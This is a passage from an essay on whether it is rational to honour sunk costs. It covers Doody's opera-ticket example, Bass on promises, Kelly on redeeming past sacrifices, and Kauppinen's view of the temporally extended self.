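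Olivola's results are a problem for this model too. If someone else bought the ticket, Bob made no choice that he could regret, so the model predicts that he will stay at home.

### Is it rational to go to the opera?

If the opera-goer wants to hide his loss, he has some reason to go. One could object that he isn't honouring a sunk cost, because his reason is the story he wants to tell about himself, not the money he spent. Doody compares this with a world where unused opera tickets explode. Going would be rational there, but only to avoid being blown up.

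He replies that the link between the sunk cost and the story is much closer, since having paid for the ticket is what makes staying at home look bad. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, he also argues that honouring sunk costs isn't a common mistake in reasoning, whether it is defined narrowly or broadly. If it means acting *only* because of the past expense, it may be irrational, but hardly anyone does it. If it includes the usual examples, people do it all the time, but it isn't always irrational.

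Bass raises a similar problem about promises in *Sunk Costs*. Suppose you promised a dying friend something that nobody else knows about. Keeping the promise will bring you no benefit, and breaking it would be slightly convenient. If the past matters only through its effect on the future, you should break it. We could avoid this conclusion by saying you value being someone who keeps promises, and would lose that by breaking this one. But a man with an opera ticket could also say he values being someone who honours sunk costs. Bass concludes that the standard theory is incomplete, since it puts no limits on what people can value and so can't treat the two cases differently. Most of us would say the difference is obvious, because you owe something to your friend and the man owes nothing to his ticket, but this is a claim about what is worth caring about, which the standard theory leaves out.

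Kelly holds in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) that what we do now can sometimes redeem what happened earlier. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his example of someone who wants other people's sacrifices not to have been in vain. If your parents spent years building a school and died before it was finished, you might reasonably want to finish it for their sake, even if you would otherwise prefer a different project.

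Wanting to redeem past sacrifices is a more admirable motive than hiding a loss, but it can be dangerous. Eyster and colleagues quote a senior member of the Irish Republican Army who said in 1978 that the violence had achieved virtually nothing, but that his side couldn't stop and admit that its dead had died for nothing. Kelly thinks past sacrifices are redeemed only if they help achieve what people made them for. Continuing a hopeless war doesn't do that, and it adds more deaths to redeem. Doody also doubts that Kelly can explain why the man who bought his opera ticket only to have the option of going would make himself go. He wanted to see the opera only if he was in the mood, so he doesn't redeem anything by sitting through it when he isn't.

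In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen agrees with Kelly that we can change the significance of the past, but thinks it is irrational to honour a cost that is really sunk. He counts a past investment as sunk only if nothing you do can make a noteworthy difference to how good it was for you. He imagines Jerry, a lawyer and former addict who has to choose between two equally good jobs, one with immigrants and one with young people who have drug problems. If Jerry takes the second job, his worst years will have been good for something, because he can use what he learned in them to help others. Kauppinen thinks this gives Jerry a reason to take that job.

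Kauppinen thinks that someone who pays $120 to see one band, and is then offered a free ticket to see another she likes more, should use the free ticket. Buying a ticket isn't a major project in her life, so using the ticket she bought would do almost nothing to make her past better. He accepts that her preferences could be consistent if she cared about using the ticket she had paid for. To call her irrational, he has to say that some things aren't worth caring about, and he agrees with Broome that the theory of rational choice needs a constraint of this kind.

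On Kauppinen's view, the opera-goer is probably making a mistake, because going makes his past look better without improving it. Doody would answer that the opera-goer wants his past to look better. Sometimes that is a good reason to go. For example, a politician who has just spent public money on an opera house would be wise to be seen there.

Wanting to hide a loss is a worse reason for a man to go to the opera when he is hiding it only from himself. Doody accepts that people may have to be unaware of this desire for it to work, because a man who knows he is going in order to hide a loss can't easily convince himself that there was no loss. So if he thinks clearly about why he is going, he loses much of his reason to go.

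On the earlier figures, he values an evening at the opera 10 less than an evening at home, so he should also go for the sake of the story only if hiding the loss is worth more than 10 to him. Hiding it might be worth that much if his wife told him not to buy the ticket. If nobody else knows about the ticket, he could admit that he guessed wrong about his mood and skip the three hours at the opera.

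Sticking to a past choice also seems reasonable when someone had no settled preference to begin with. IESE, a business school, describes a paper in which Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie argue that this is often true of people choosing between two options. They have to pick one anyway, and sticking with it gives them some consistency and stability. Suppose the camper couldn't decide between a walk by the lake and a walk in the woods, chose the lake more or less at random, and is now halfway there. If she keeps going, an onlooker might conclude that she prefers lakes, and so might she, even though she only wanted to stop deciding.
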